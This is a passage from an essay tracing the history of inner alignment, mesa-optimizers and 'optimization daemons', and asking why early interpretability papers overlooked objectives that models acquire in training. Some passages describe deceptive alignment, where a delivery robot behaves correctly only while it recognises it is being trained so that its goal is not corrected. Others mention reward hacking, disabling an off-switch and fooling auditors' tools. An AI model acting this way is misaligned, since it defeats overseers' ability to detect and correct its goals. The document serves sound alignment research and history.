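People who hold this view often cite human evolution as a case where this has already happened. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave a short version of the argument in a talk at Google, transcribed as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares observed that natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced a general intelligence, and that it selected brains only for genetic fitness. Yet people care about love, justice, good food and much else. On the ancestral savanna, these things went along with surviving and having children, but people came to value them for their own sake, and many now use birth control. The brains that natural selection produced had other goals even though its criterion was complete.

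Soares expected that if designers treat a network as a black box and adjust it until it scores very well, this would select a goal that correlates strongly with their objective during training but diverges sharply from it in some new environments. He did not think machines would spontaneously develop human desires or rebel against their code, which he called a confused idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, had asked in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay usually dated to 2007, why natural selection gave people any motive besides genetic fitness. Human brains can work out which actions lead to more descendants, but people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Our ancestors did not know what genetic fitness was, so they could not have aimed at it, whereas they could easily aim at food and company. Something similar could happen to the delivery robot.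 Early in training, it may be able to detect a bright light long before it can connect the address on an order with a particular person.

Soares also explained why a wrong goal may be worse than a wrong belief. A robot with an inaccurate map will fail to get where it is going, so it has a reason to correct the map, and until then its mistakes limit what it can achieve. A robot heading for the wrong house has no reason to correct its goal, because by the standard of that goal nothing has gone wrong, and it can use all its skill to get there.

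A single case shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind that pursues others, but it does not show how often this happens. Natural selection also differs from neural network training in that it acts on DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, while a training algorithm adjusts each weight in a network directly. Even researchers who use the analogy have warned against relying on it too heavily.

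### What was in print by the end of 2017

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea back to a message that Wei Dai sent to an online discussion list on December 31, 2003. In Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, Yudkowsky later gave the name "daemon" to a system that a strong optimization process has turned into an optimizer in its own right. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection.

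Yudkowsky's example from AI differs from the delivery robot, because the AI itself does the optimizing. A very advanced AI improves one of its internal parts so intensively that the part takes over and starts to maximize something that used to go along with having more memory available. To prevent this, he wanted at least one of the following to be true wherever strong optimization takes place:

- The optimization is too weak to produce a daemon, and people have good grounds for knowing this. He thought that it was too weak in all the systems of the time.
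- The possible solutions are too limited to include a daemon. He thought that a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons would probably be safe.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons.
- Any thinking systems that the AI creates share all its goals and safety properties.

He did not suggest that people examine a trained system to find out whether it contains a daemon.

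Jessica Taylor, who led the team for MIRI's machine learning agenda, discussed this problem in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* In her example, an agent wants to build a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can study rocketry, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that works but also carries robots that serve the aliens' purposes.

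In Taylor's more precise version of the example, a design counts as successful if its hash, a string of bits computed from the design, begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial would take about $2^{100}$ guesses, but checking one takes a single calculation. The aliens know of two successful designs, one harmless and one treacherous, and they give the agent the treacherous one. The agent accepts it because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery. Taylor found it odd that the aliens knew something the agent did not, since the agent is running the simulation and should in principle be able to learn everything they know and then ignore their advice.

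Twelve days later she published *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, which grew out of conversations with colleagues and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI. A reader later objected that a well-built mind might not develop sophisticated daemons, since the parts of the human brain that process vision never seem to attempt a takeover.

Taylor wrote that her first post mostly restated comments by Christiano, so he must have made them by February 2017, though their exact dates are unconfirmed. His better-known remarks seem to have come later. In a post that appears to date from 2018, he wrote that aligning AI built with familiar methods might be impossible, and that one of the most likely reasons was the difficulty of making systems behave well in the worst case. He added that this would also require an "unlucky empirical situation," and linked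 those words to the Arbital page on daemons.

The earlier texts had different audiences:

| Text | Date | Where it appeared and who was likely to read it | Did it mention interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's page on Arbital | Probably 2016, unconfirmed | An online encyclopedia, mostly for people already interested in alignment | No |
| Taylor's first post | February 11, 2017 | A forum for research on idealized agents, mostly for specialists | No, though it mentioned informed oversight |
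| Soares's talk for MIRI | Probably 2017, unconfirmed | Google employees, then readers of the institute's website | Yes, as something that "standard" transparency research did not provide |

More widely circulated overviews said little or nothing about daemons. Taylor presented the machine learning agenda to a general audience at a 2016 effective altruism conference. Her written version, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, describes six problems, including plagiarized stories, toxic sandwiches and a robot that seizes its own reward button. In none of the six does a system develop a goal of its own even though its designer rewarded the right thing.

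The same was true of the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a long survey that Richard Mallah prepared for a conference in January 2017 with feedback from Christiano, Taylor and Soares. Its table of contents has headings for the interpretability of black boxes and for transparent reinforcement learners, but none for daemons or learned optimizers.

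In *AI alignment*, an introduction to the field, Yudkowsky (2015) complained that no good introductory article existed. A draft outline on that page includes transparency among its recommended design principles but does not list daemons among its open problems.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the standard account of the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019). They replaced the word "daemon" because they thought it made the systems sound too much like people. They first distinguished what people have optimized a system to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They called a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through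 possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

A training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues called it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the network it produces also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that they used "mesa" as the opposite of "meta." A mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process, whereas a meta-optimizer is one level above it. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

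The designer writes the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training.

This gives the designer two separate tasks. *Outer alignment* means closing the specification gap, which lies between what she intends and the base objective. *Inner alignment* means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The drug recommender that ignored whether patients took their pills was a failure of outer alignment, and better inner alignment would only have made it follow the wrong objective more closely.

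Hubinger and colleagues illustrated a failure of inner alignment with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training every door is red. An agent that tries to reach doors therefore earns the same points as one that tries to reach red things. If the doors are then blue and some other objects are red, the first agent goes to a blue door, while the second finds its way just as skillfully to a red object and earns nothing. They called the second agent *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not across all the situations it might meet. A *robustly aligned* agent has an objective that agrees with the base objective across those situations too.

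Whether the delivery robot is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works inside. One robot might rely on many learned reactions, such as turning toward a light and steering away from cars. Another might have a map of the street, consider several routes and choose the one most likely to end at a lit porch. An observer inferring a goal from their behavior would conclude that both aim for lit porches. Hubinger and colleagues called such an inferred goal the *behavioral objective*. Both robots fail to bring the customer her dinner, but only the second has a mesa-objective.

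### When training might produce an optimizer

A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a few fixed rules, so training need not produce one that searches. The best chess programs of 2019, by contrast, searched through possible moves using a procedure their designers had written by hand. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn one.

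They used a simple model to explain why varied tasks should favor search. Suppose a system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different way of acting. The training process can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate behaviors in half. It spends $f(x)$ bits on building a system that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation, and divides the rest equally among the $N$ kinds. The amount of optimization that goes into each situation is then

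$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to share its effort among all the situations, but the system can devote its whole search to the one in front of it. For example, let $P$ be 900 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$, both invented for illustration:

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Total per situation without search | Best amount of search ($x$) | Total per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 | 1 | 450.5 |
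| 10 | 90 | 5 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Search makes almost no difference when there are two kinds of situation, but when there are 100, it is best to put everything into building a system that searches, which more than triples the total.

Search can also be a compact solution. A general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. Training usually favors simple solutions, so it might produce the general procedure even if it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues thought training might also produce search in large networks, in networks that can store intermediate results, and on tasks that involve predicting people. A system that can model how a person chooses between options already has much of what it needs to make choices itself.

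These considerations show only that an optimizer would score well. Training changes a network in small steps, so it is unlikely to reach a design if the intermediate designs do worse. A search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested ways to make mesa-optimizers less likely, such as training many narrow systems instead of one general system, or penalizing a network for using a lot of computing time.

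The idea of a penalty is related to a question Christiano asked in *Open question* in 2018, when the older term "daemon" was still in use. He wondered whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could ever contain a daemon. Suppose a daemon reasons about whether it should make good predictions and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just make good predictions, and it could never decide against making them. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a version of this as a "speculative conjecture." Even if the conjecture is true, it would be hard to use, because no practical training method finds the smallest circuit for a difficult task.

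Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. They argued from theory rather than experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. They said that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledged that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. They called natural selection an "evocative analogy" and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. LessWrong's later statement that a mesa-optimizer will typically have a different goal from its developers' therefore goes beyond what they established. Researchers have since trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new settings, but others doubt that today's models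 have objectives in this sense at all.

They worried most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Suppose a far more capable delivery robot, whose objective is to go to lit porches, understands that it is in training. It can predict that if it goes to the wrong house, training will change its weights, and it might then no longer go to lit porches. So it brings every meal to the right person throughout training. Varying the porch lights would have exposed the ordinary robot, but this one would pass that test too if it recognized the test as part of training.

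### A reason to look inside when the objective is right

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations because the formal objective leaves something out. The argument from acquired objectives applies even when the formal objective is complete. A flawless objective doesn't determine whether training produces the agent whose goal is to reach doors or the one whose goal is to reach red things, and further tests in similar situations can't tell the two apart. Someone therefore has to find out which goal the system is pursuing.

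The robot's owner also has to use the answer differently from the doctor choosing between two drugs. The doctor was looking for a consideration that the designer forgot, but the owner has already written down everything she wants. She needs to know whether the robot is heading for the customer or for the light. If it is heading for the light, she should change the training and keep the reward the same.

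Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends partly on what happens inside it, because two systems can behave identically when only one of them is searching. They noted that researchers could not easily check whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks were hard to interpret and nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer.

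Soares had already given this reason in his talk. He said that the most important part of alignment was being able to "crack open the hood" and check whether a system's internal targets match the ones its designers are selecting for. In a note to the transcript, he added that people sometimes classed this as transparency, but that the usual research on algorithmic transparency was not really addressing the problem. He preferred the word "understanding." So at least one person at MIRI had noticed that interpretability researchers were working on a different problem, but few of them are likely to have read his note.

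Interpretability researchers came close to giving this reason by late 2019. That November, Hubinger published an account of Chris Olah's views on the safety of advanced AI. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped, among other things, that interpretability would let people audit a trained model and catch problems before anyone deployed it. An acquired objective would be one such problem. The account is weak evidence of what other interpretability researchers thought, because it reports one colleague's opinions and Hubinger was already convinced that acquired objectives mattered. It does show a change of emphasis from 2016, when the safety agenda that Olah wrote with Dario Amodei and others mentioned transparency only among related subjects.

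In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the reason explicit. He wrote that the way people train AI systems could lead them to develop an ability to deceive and an inclination to seek power. Without seeing inside the models, he argued, researchers would struggle to detect such tendencies or to show convincingly that they exist. This reason doesn't depend on anyone having left something out of the objective. Amodei's company does this kind of research, so he had an interest in its importance.

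## Why the interpretability papers did not consider acquired objectives

No one who wrote the interpretability papers of 2016 and 2017 seems to have said why they left out acquired objectives. They explained what they chose to study and why, but people rarely record why an idea did not occur to them. They may have been writing about systems too simple to have goals. They may have assumed that a trained system pursues whatever objective its designer gave it, or have seen no evidence that it might not. Regulators may have been asking them for something else. Or they may have had no contact with the circle of people who had the idea.

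A good explanation also has to fit the safety agendas of 2016, which made nearly the same omission even though they were about robots and other agents. It can't imply that acquired objectives were unthinkable, because a few people in and around MIRI were discussing them.

### How complete the omission was

The nearest thing to a counterexample is a talk by Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on how interpretability could help with the long-term safety of AI. She gave it in December 2017 at a NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning and summarized it in the institute's *Deep Safety* (2017). She suggested that designers who want an agent to be indifferent to being switched off could check whether it has an internal representation of the off-switch and whether its decisions depend on that representation. They could also look for representations of irreversible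 states, such as "broken" or "stuck," and check whether the agent's decisions depend on features specific to its training environment.

For the delivery robot, the lit porch is such a feature, and an owner who followed Krakovna's advice would probably have found it. She would still not have known what the robot was heading for, because a robot looking for the customer could also use the light. Krakovna wrote about ensuring that safe behavior carries over to new situations. Her examples of unsafe behavior were reward hacking and disabling an off-switch, and an agent might do either while pursuing exactly the reward its designer wrote.

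Krakovna also reported that the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, in a keynote at the same conference, asked how people would get AI systems to share their values. He said it might be important that the systems "actually care about what we care about." His remark concerns the systems' own goals more than the rewards people write for them. But in the passage she quoted, he did not say how a system with the right reward might come to care about something else.

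The Future of Life Institute's survey of January 2017 has a heading for "goal stability" under consistent decision making, but its one subheading, "Nontransitive Options," suggests a concern with circular preferences rather than with goals that training produces. Outside interpretability research, Soares and Taylor had discussed goals that training or search could produce by accident, so the idea was not absent from the period. The claim that interpretability researchers omitted it is safest when limited to the four position papers, because the literature was already large and a single sentence elsewhere could refute a broader claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim might also deny that they omitted the idea, on the grounds that incompleteness covers it.

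### Predictors and agents

The simplest explanation is that the papers were mostly about programs that make predictions, and a program that tells huskies from wolves has no goal worth looking for. Lipton said that his paper dealt mainly with supervised learning. He referred readers interested in reinforcement learning to a 2013 paper by Anca Dragan and co-authors, who studied how a robot can move so that an onlooker can tell what it is reaching for. Even in that study, the researchers had chosen the robot's goal.

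Researchers also had a reasonable basis for worrying less about predictors. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a system that only makes recommendations usually has limited potential to cause harm, whereas one that directly controls an industrial process can cause harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee.

This explanation works less well for Doshi-Velez and Kim. Their first sentence cites programs that had outperformed people at Atari games, Go and poker, and they later mentioned self-driving cars and a "safe healthcare agent." They also began their description of mismatched objectives with "the agent's algorithm," though that phrase alone is weak evidence, because researchers often use "agent" loosely and the examples that followed were a clinical system and a model of engine data. Other interpretability researchers were interested in agents too. In 2017, the organizers of the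 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, listed reinforcement learning among its topics.

The safety agendas are stronger evidence against the narrow-scope explanation. Amodei and colleagues wrote about an office-cleaning robot, which is clearly an agent, but did not ask whether a correct reward could produce a robot with a different goal. If writing about agents had been enough to suggest the idea, their paper should have contained it. A narrow scope can explain why some writers had no occasion to think of acquired objectives, but most of those who had the occasion did not consider them either.

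### The written objective as the system's goal

The interpretability researchers may have assumed that a trained system optimizes its formal objective. If so, they would have attributed any failure that remained under a correct objective to bad data or some other error, and would not have looked for a wrong goal. None of them stated this assumption; it is inferred from how they classified failures.

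Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as harm that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. These are all things a designer does. Under this definition, training the delivery robot only in the evening was carelessness about the learning process, which fairly describes the owner's mistake but leaves out what the robot learned from that training.

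Doshi-Velez and Kim used "reliability" and "robustness" to describe whether algorithms "reach certain levels of performance" when inputs or parameters vary. Suppose two delivery robots each deliver 98 of 100 meals correctly on unfamiliar streets. The first drops its remaining two meals on the steps, and the second carries its two to neighbors with lit porches. By this standard the robots are equally robust because they have the same success rate. Someone who judges performance in new situations this way will notice that both robots need improvement, but not that the second is pursuing a different goal.

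Researchers had found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. This failure did not fit the usual categories well. Lipton pointed out that it was not overfitting in the classical sense, because the network still did well on ordinary test data. He described the failures as mistakes that a person wouldn't make, but did not analyze them further.

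He took a similar approach to when someone might be comfortable handing control to a model. If the model tends to make mistakes only where people also make them, he wrote, then handing over control has no expected downside. If it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, human supervision may always be worth keeping. This makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, but the owner of a delivery robot would also want to know where the robot was trying to go.

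Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that the agent's algorithm "may be optimizing an incomplete objective." If they meant the training algorithm, this is true whenever the loss is incomplete. If they meant the trained agent, they were assuming that it had acquired the objective used to train it. The sentence makes sense either way, which suggests that they saw no need to distinguish the training algorithm from the trained agent.

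Some safety researchers noticed the underlying ambiguity but still attributed it to the designer's instructions. In her Future of Life Institute report, for example, Krakovna described inverse reward design, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors had proposed for an agent whose designer has written a reward that produces the right behavior in training. Suppose the training environment contains no lava, and the agent later meets some. Rewards that penalize, ignore or favor lava would all have led to the same behavior in training, so the agent treats all three as equally likely to be what the designer wanted and cautiously avoids the lava.

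This is the same ambiguity as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, where every door is red during training and an agent can learn to seek either doors or red things. Inverse reward design handles the ambiguity by making the agent uncertain about what its designer meant. The method therefore assumes that the agent is trying to find out what the designer meant, and it would not help if the agent had already learned to prefer lava.

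Later work by the same researchers also fits the explanation. In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez wrote that many applications have errors caused by problems with the data. Their example was a lane-following program for self-driving cars that was trained in sunny places and might not work in snow. By then Hubinger and colleagues had published their account of mesa-optimizers, but Kim and Doshi-Velez did not discuss learned goals.

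In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a December 2023 talk to alignment researchers, Been Kim divided the alignment problem into a technical question, how to encode human values in a machine, and a normative one, which values to encode (Kim, 2023). Neither question is about whether a machine adopts the values people encode. She expected unwelcome surprises to come from concepts that machines have and people lack, and thought interpretability should help people learn some of those concepts.

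Kim's main example was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. She and her colleagues extracted concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters, who then did better on positions they hadn't seen before. In one position AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players conventionally value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together, and gained a lasting advantage. The grandmasters found its ideas clever but hard to spot, though it was plainly playing to win. The example was about a machine pursuing a familiar goal by unfamiliar means, so the framing had changed little in six years. However, a single talk is limited evidence of what Kim believed, and she did not mention her 2017 paper's omission.

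The assumption does not fit everyone. Taylor and Yudkowsky both worked on MIRI's machine learning agenda and wrote about optimization daemons, Yudkowsky probably in the same year and Taylor in February 2017. Paul Christiano, who was discussing daemons with Taylor by then, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others. So at least some of the people behind the safety agendas could imagine, at the time or within months, a system with a goal its designer never wrote. We need another explanation for why they left it out of the agendas.

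### Problems ready for experiment

One possible reason is that both agendas focused on problems researchers could already study. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today," and they proposed experiments for each one. They thought much public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, and that this could lead to unnecessary, imprecise speculation. Taylor and colleagues likewise set out to highlight topics that "appear tractable today."

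Both groups stated that they chose problems this way, but neither mentioned considering daemons, so it is an inference that they did and rejected them on these grounds. Daemons would certainly have had trouble meeting the standard. Yudkowsky himself thought that the optimization in all the systems of the time was too weak to produce one, and the best example anyone could have given a reviewer was natural selection.

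The standard was looser for MIRI than for Amodei and colleagues, though. Taylor and colleagues wrote that their solutions had to work for systems much more capable than any in existence, and that they spent more time on entirely new research directions than on ones that could build on existing programs. They discussed a system that hides defects in its objective from its programmers, which was not a common problem in 2016. A lack of examples can't be the whole reason they left out daemons.

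The lack of experimental evidence for acquired objectives is an even weaker explanation for why the interpretability papers did not consider them. Lipton's paper and Doshi-Velez and Kim's were both position papers without experiments, about a concept that had no agreed definition. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field's main problem was too little emphasis on clear, testable hypotheses. They complained that researchers often relied on striking pictures that could create a false sense of understanding, and that many never ran controlled experiments on whether their explanations helped anyone. In such a field, an idea did not need experimental support to be published. But Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to make the field more rigorous, to "formalize these notions and make them evidence-based," so they may have been reluctant to add another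 conjecture.

The evidence was also missing partly because so few people looked for it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin needed only 20 photographs to train a classifier that relied on snow. Someone who suspected that an agent might learn to seek red things could have tested this in 2016 by training it in mazes with red doors and then painting the doors blue. That would have taken more work than the snow classifier, but the tools existed. Researchers had already trained agents to play Atari games, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's references include OpenAI Gym, a public collection of environments for reinforcement learning.

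### Regulators, courts and the Pentagon

The authors were most explicit about who was asking for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the need for a rigorous definition of interpretability urgent, and the first reason they gave was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and due to apply from 2018. They cited an article by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, who argued that the regulation would create a "right to explanation" for people significantly affected by an algorithm's decisions. Lawyers soon disputed whether the regulation contained such a right, but many machine learning researchers expected to have to comply with one.

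Lipton wrote that politicians, journalists and researchers also wanted to check whether automated decisions met ethical standards. Courts were already using programs to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and he asked how anyone could be sure the predictions did not discriminate by race. He added that the European rules also called for people to be able to contest decisions. An explanation would then have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and there would have to be a way to change the decision if they were. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her debts exceed 40% of her income. She can use her payslips to show that the figure is 30% and ask the bank to reconsider.

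An explanation of this kind takes the system's purpose for granted. The applicant wants to know whether the bank's criteria were fair and correctly applied. If they were unfair, she wants someone at the bank to answer for it. It would be natural for researchers who had her in mind to look for faults in what the bank decided to measure, rather than ask whether its program had developed a purpose of its own.

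Finale Doshi-Velez spoke about accountability in December 2017 at the NIPS workshop *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. In the abstract of her talk, *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (Doshi-Velez, 2017), she wrote of holding "the creators of these systems accountable" and said she would discuss the role of explanation under the law. The workshop's organizers listed privacy, ethics, liability and accountability among the social issues it would involve. She gave the talk ten months after her paper with Kim, so it confirms her interest in accountability but does not prove that this interest shaped the paper.

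Demand also came from the US Defense Department, whose research agency, DARPA, invited proposals in 2016 for a program on explainable AI. The program was meant to help users understand AI systems, trust them when appropriate and manage them. DARPA wanted explanations for analysts who sort through large amounts of data and for operators of autonomous systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not cite the program, so we can only guess whether it influenced their argument. The operator of an autonomous vehicle would clearly want to know what objective the vehicle is pursuing, so the program gave researchers at least as much reason to think about acquired objectives as to ignore them.

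The same difficulty affects the legal demand. If a bank's lending program had learned to pursue something that nobody at the bank wanted, it would be harder to decide who was responsible, so the case should have interested a researcher who cared about accountability. Kim and Doshi-Velez later defined accountability as being able to tell whether a system is "behaving as promised," and a robot that takes dinner to the wrong house is not behaving as promised.

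The interpretability researchers had more than legal demands in mind. The abstract of Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2017 conference tutorial lists safety and non-discrimination among the things people use explanations to assess. Amodei and colleagues explicitly set aside fairness, privacy and policy to write about accidents, and they still traced failures to the designer's objective and the training process. Demand from regulators and courts explains well why the interpretability papers contain so many examples about loans, job applications and prison sentences, but the researchers could have used all of these examples and still added a sentence on acquired objectives.

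### Who read whom

Interpretability and AI safety researchers cited one another, and Chris Olah belonged to both fields, which suggests that they were not separate communities. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited three works on safety in their opening paragraph: a 2013 review by Clemens Otte, Varshney and Alemzadeh's paper, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also thanked Ian Goodfellow for his feedback. Later that year, according to Krakovna's Future of Life Institute report, he told a workshop on aligned AI that an advanced agent might inadvertently seek out inputs that fool its reward function. Among safety researchers, Taylor and colleagues reviewed LIME and short lists of readable rules.

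Doshi-Velez and Kim cited *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a work on nondiscrimination. The citation is accurate, because the chapter opens with a bank whose mortgage program seems to discriminate by race, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example to argue that people should be able to inspect such programs. Both men are much better known for writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines, so the citation is weak evidence that Doshi-Velez and Kim were unfamiliar with their other work, but no evidence that they misunderstood it.

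The connection was even closer in Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016). Krakovna was an established AI safety advocate, and Doshi-Velez would soon publish the incompleteness argument. In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, released that June, they tried to make a type of neural network used for speech and translation easier to understand by combining it with a simpler statistical model. They found that the two learned complementary information about text. In a November version, they cited Lipton and explained that understanding such networks could be useful because of the danger of error. Neural networks perform as well as people most of the time, they wrote, but can do very badly on "seemingly easy cases."

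Krakovna's earlier views suggest what Doshi-Velez would have learned if the two had discussed AI risk. In the slides *AI risk*, Krakovna (2014) listed the "misspecification / misalignment of values" among the dangers of advanced AI and explained it as "setting omitted variables to extreme values." Stuart Russell described the same problem that year, in which a system sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. It also closely resembles what Doshi-Velez and Kim called a mismatched objective. Contact with AI safety researchers was therefore more likely to reinforce the incompleteness argument than to reveal that it overlooked acquired objectives.

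Contact increased at the end of 2017. Dario Amodei spoke at the same workshop as Doshi-Velez, in a session listed only as *Invited talk 6* (2017). The organizers of the *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium where Krakovna spoke included "safe AI" among the fields that interpretability could affect. They described these threads as deeply related but "often considered in isolation," so people at the time saw some separation between them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper was the reading for an October 2018 seminar at the University of Cambridge on how to make AI systems follow their users' true intent.

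Interpretability researchers read the widely circulated safety papers, which hardly mentioned acquired objectives. Discussions of daemons took place on Arbital, on a specialist forum and in conversations around MIRI. Doshi-Velez and Kim could have read all of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without coming across the idea, although one of its co-authors was discussing the idea with Taylor around the time Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper appeared.

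The idea of acquired objectives reached interpretability research slowly, and even then people did not always treat it as a separate problem. Hubinger had done as much as anyone to define wrongly acquired objectives, but he still grouped one kind of them with ordinary robustness failures. In his 2019 account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he explained that auditing a model before its release could help with "more standard robustness problems," such as proxy alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues a stand-in for the objective used to train it. He distinguished this from deceptive alignment, in which the model might try to fool the auditors' tools. Krakovna later listed inner alignment beside outer alignment as a component of the field, and included interpretability among the lines of research that make both easier.

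### Ranking the explanations

The best explanation is that researchers assumed a trained system pursues its formal objective. This fits the interpretability papers and most of the safety research from the same years, whether on classifiers or robots. It also explains why researchers treated the cases closest to acquired objectives, such as adversarial images and the agent that meets lava, as mistakes or unclear instructions. But this is an inference, and an early draft with a passage on acquired objectives that was later cut would count heavily against it.

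The lack of evidence is the next strongest explanation, mainly because of its indirect effect. It plausibly explains why people who knew about daemons published agendas without them, and those agendas were what interpretability researchers read. Amodei, Taylor and their co-authors did say that they preferred problems people could work on immediately. The lack of evidence is much less convincing as a direct influence on Lipton or Doshi-Velez and Kim.

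A third explanation is scope. Lipton says he was writing mainly about supervised learning, and that may be enough to explain why his paper did not consider acquired objectives. Scope is a weaker explanation for Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had agents in mind at least some of the time, and it does not explain the safety agendas at all.

The demand for accountability is the explanation best supported by the papers' own text, but it ranks only fourth because it explains what they emphasized much better than what they left out. The explanation that the two communities were separate ranks last, because citations, a jointly written paper and shared conferences all contradict it. It holds only in the limited sense that a small circle within AI safety had an idea it had not yet put in the papers that outsiders read.

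## Whether a wrongly acquired objective is itself a case of incomplete formalization

Doshi-Velez and Kim could reply that their argument already covers acquired objectives. They said people need explanations when the formalization of a problem is incomplete. The owner of the delivery robot set up her problem badly, because she trained the robot only in the evening. Whether this reply works depends on how much of what she did counts as formalization.

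On the *inclusive reading*, the formalization is everything the designer gives the training process: the reward, the training situations, the kind of model and the training algorithm. The robot's preference for lit porches is then another effect of incompleteness. On the *separate reading*, the formalization is only the loss or reward. The owner's formalization was then complete, because her corrected reward had no flaws, but the robot still learned the wrong goal.

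Doshi-Velez and Kim did not have to decide whether a wrongly acquired objective counts as incomplete formalization. They listed domains and the training algorithm among the places where incompleteness might lie, which favors counting it, but under "mismatched objectives" they discussed only what a designer decides to score.

### One hundred levels with the coin at the end

The standard example of a wrongly acquired objective comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Suppose a designer trains an agent on 100 levels and the coin always lies at the right-hand end. Her reward $R$ pays 10 points for touching the coin. Another reward, $R'$, would pay 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing moves, its average training score is

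$$S_R(\pi) = \frac{R(\pi, 1) + R(\pi, 2) + \cdots + R(\pi, 100)}{100}$$

where $R(\pi, i)$ is the reward it earns on level $i$. In every training level, an agent that reaches the end also reaches the coin, so $R(\pi, i) = R'(\pi, i)$ for every level and every policy. It follows that

$$S_R(\pi) = S_{R'}(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

$R$ and $R'$ therefore give the same points for the same moves during training. Training scores cannot show which of the two a designer wrote, and more levels of the same kind would not help, because each would add the same amount to both totals.

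Now compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that seeks the end of the level, assuming that both are skilled enough to finish every level:

| Levels | Average score of the coin-seeker | Average score of the end-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training levels, coin always at the end | 10 | 10 |
| 100 new levels, coin elsewhere; the end-seeker bumps into it in 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 training levels, coin moved in 2; the end-seeker misses both | 10 | 9.8 |

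In the last row, the coin-seeker finally gets the higher training score, though only by 0.2 points. Until the coin moves, the score can't determine which agent the designer gets. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), that depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random weights it starts with.

### The argument for including the training environment

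John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued for a version of the inclusive reading in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If no policy would have earned more reward in training, the bad policy was optimal under the reward and training environment the designer specified, so the specification is at fault. If some policy would have earned more, the training algorithm failed to find it. Perfect optimization rules out the second case, so every wrongly acquired objective would then be a failure of outer alignment.

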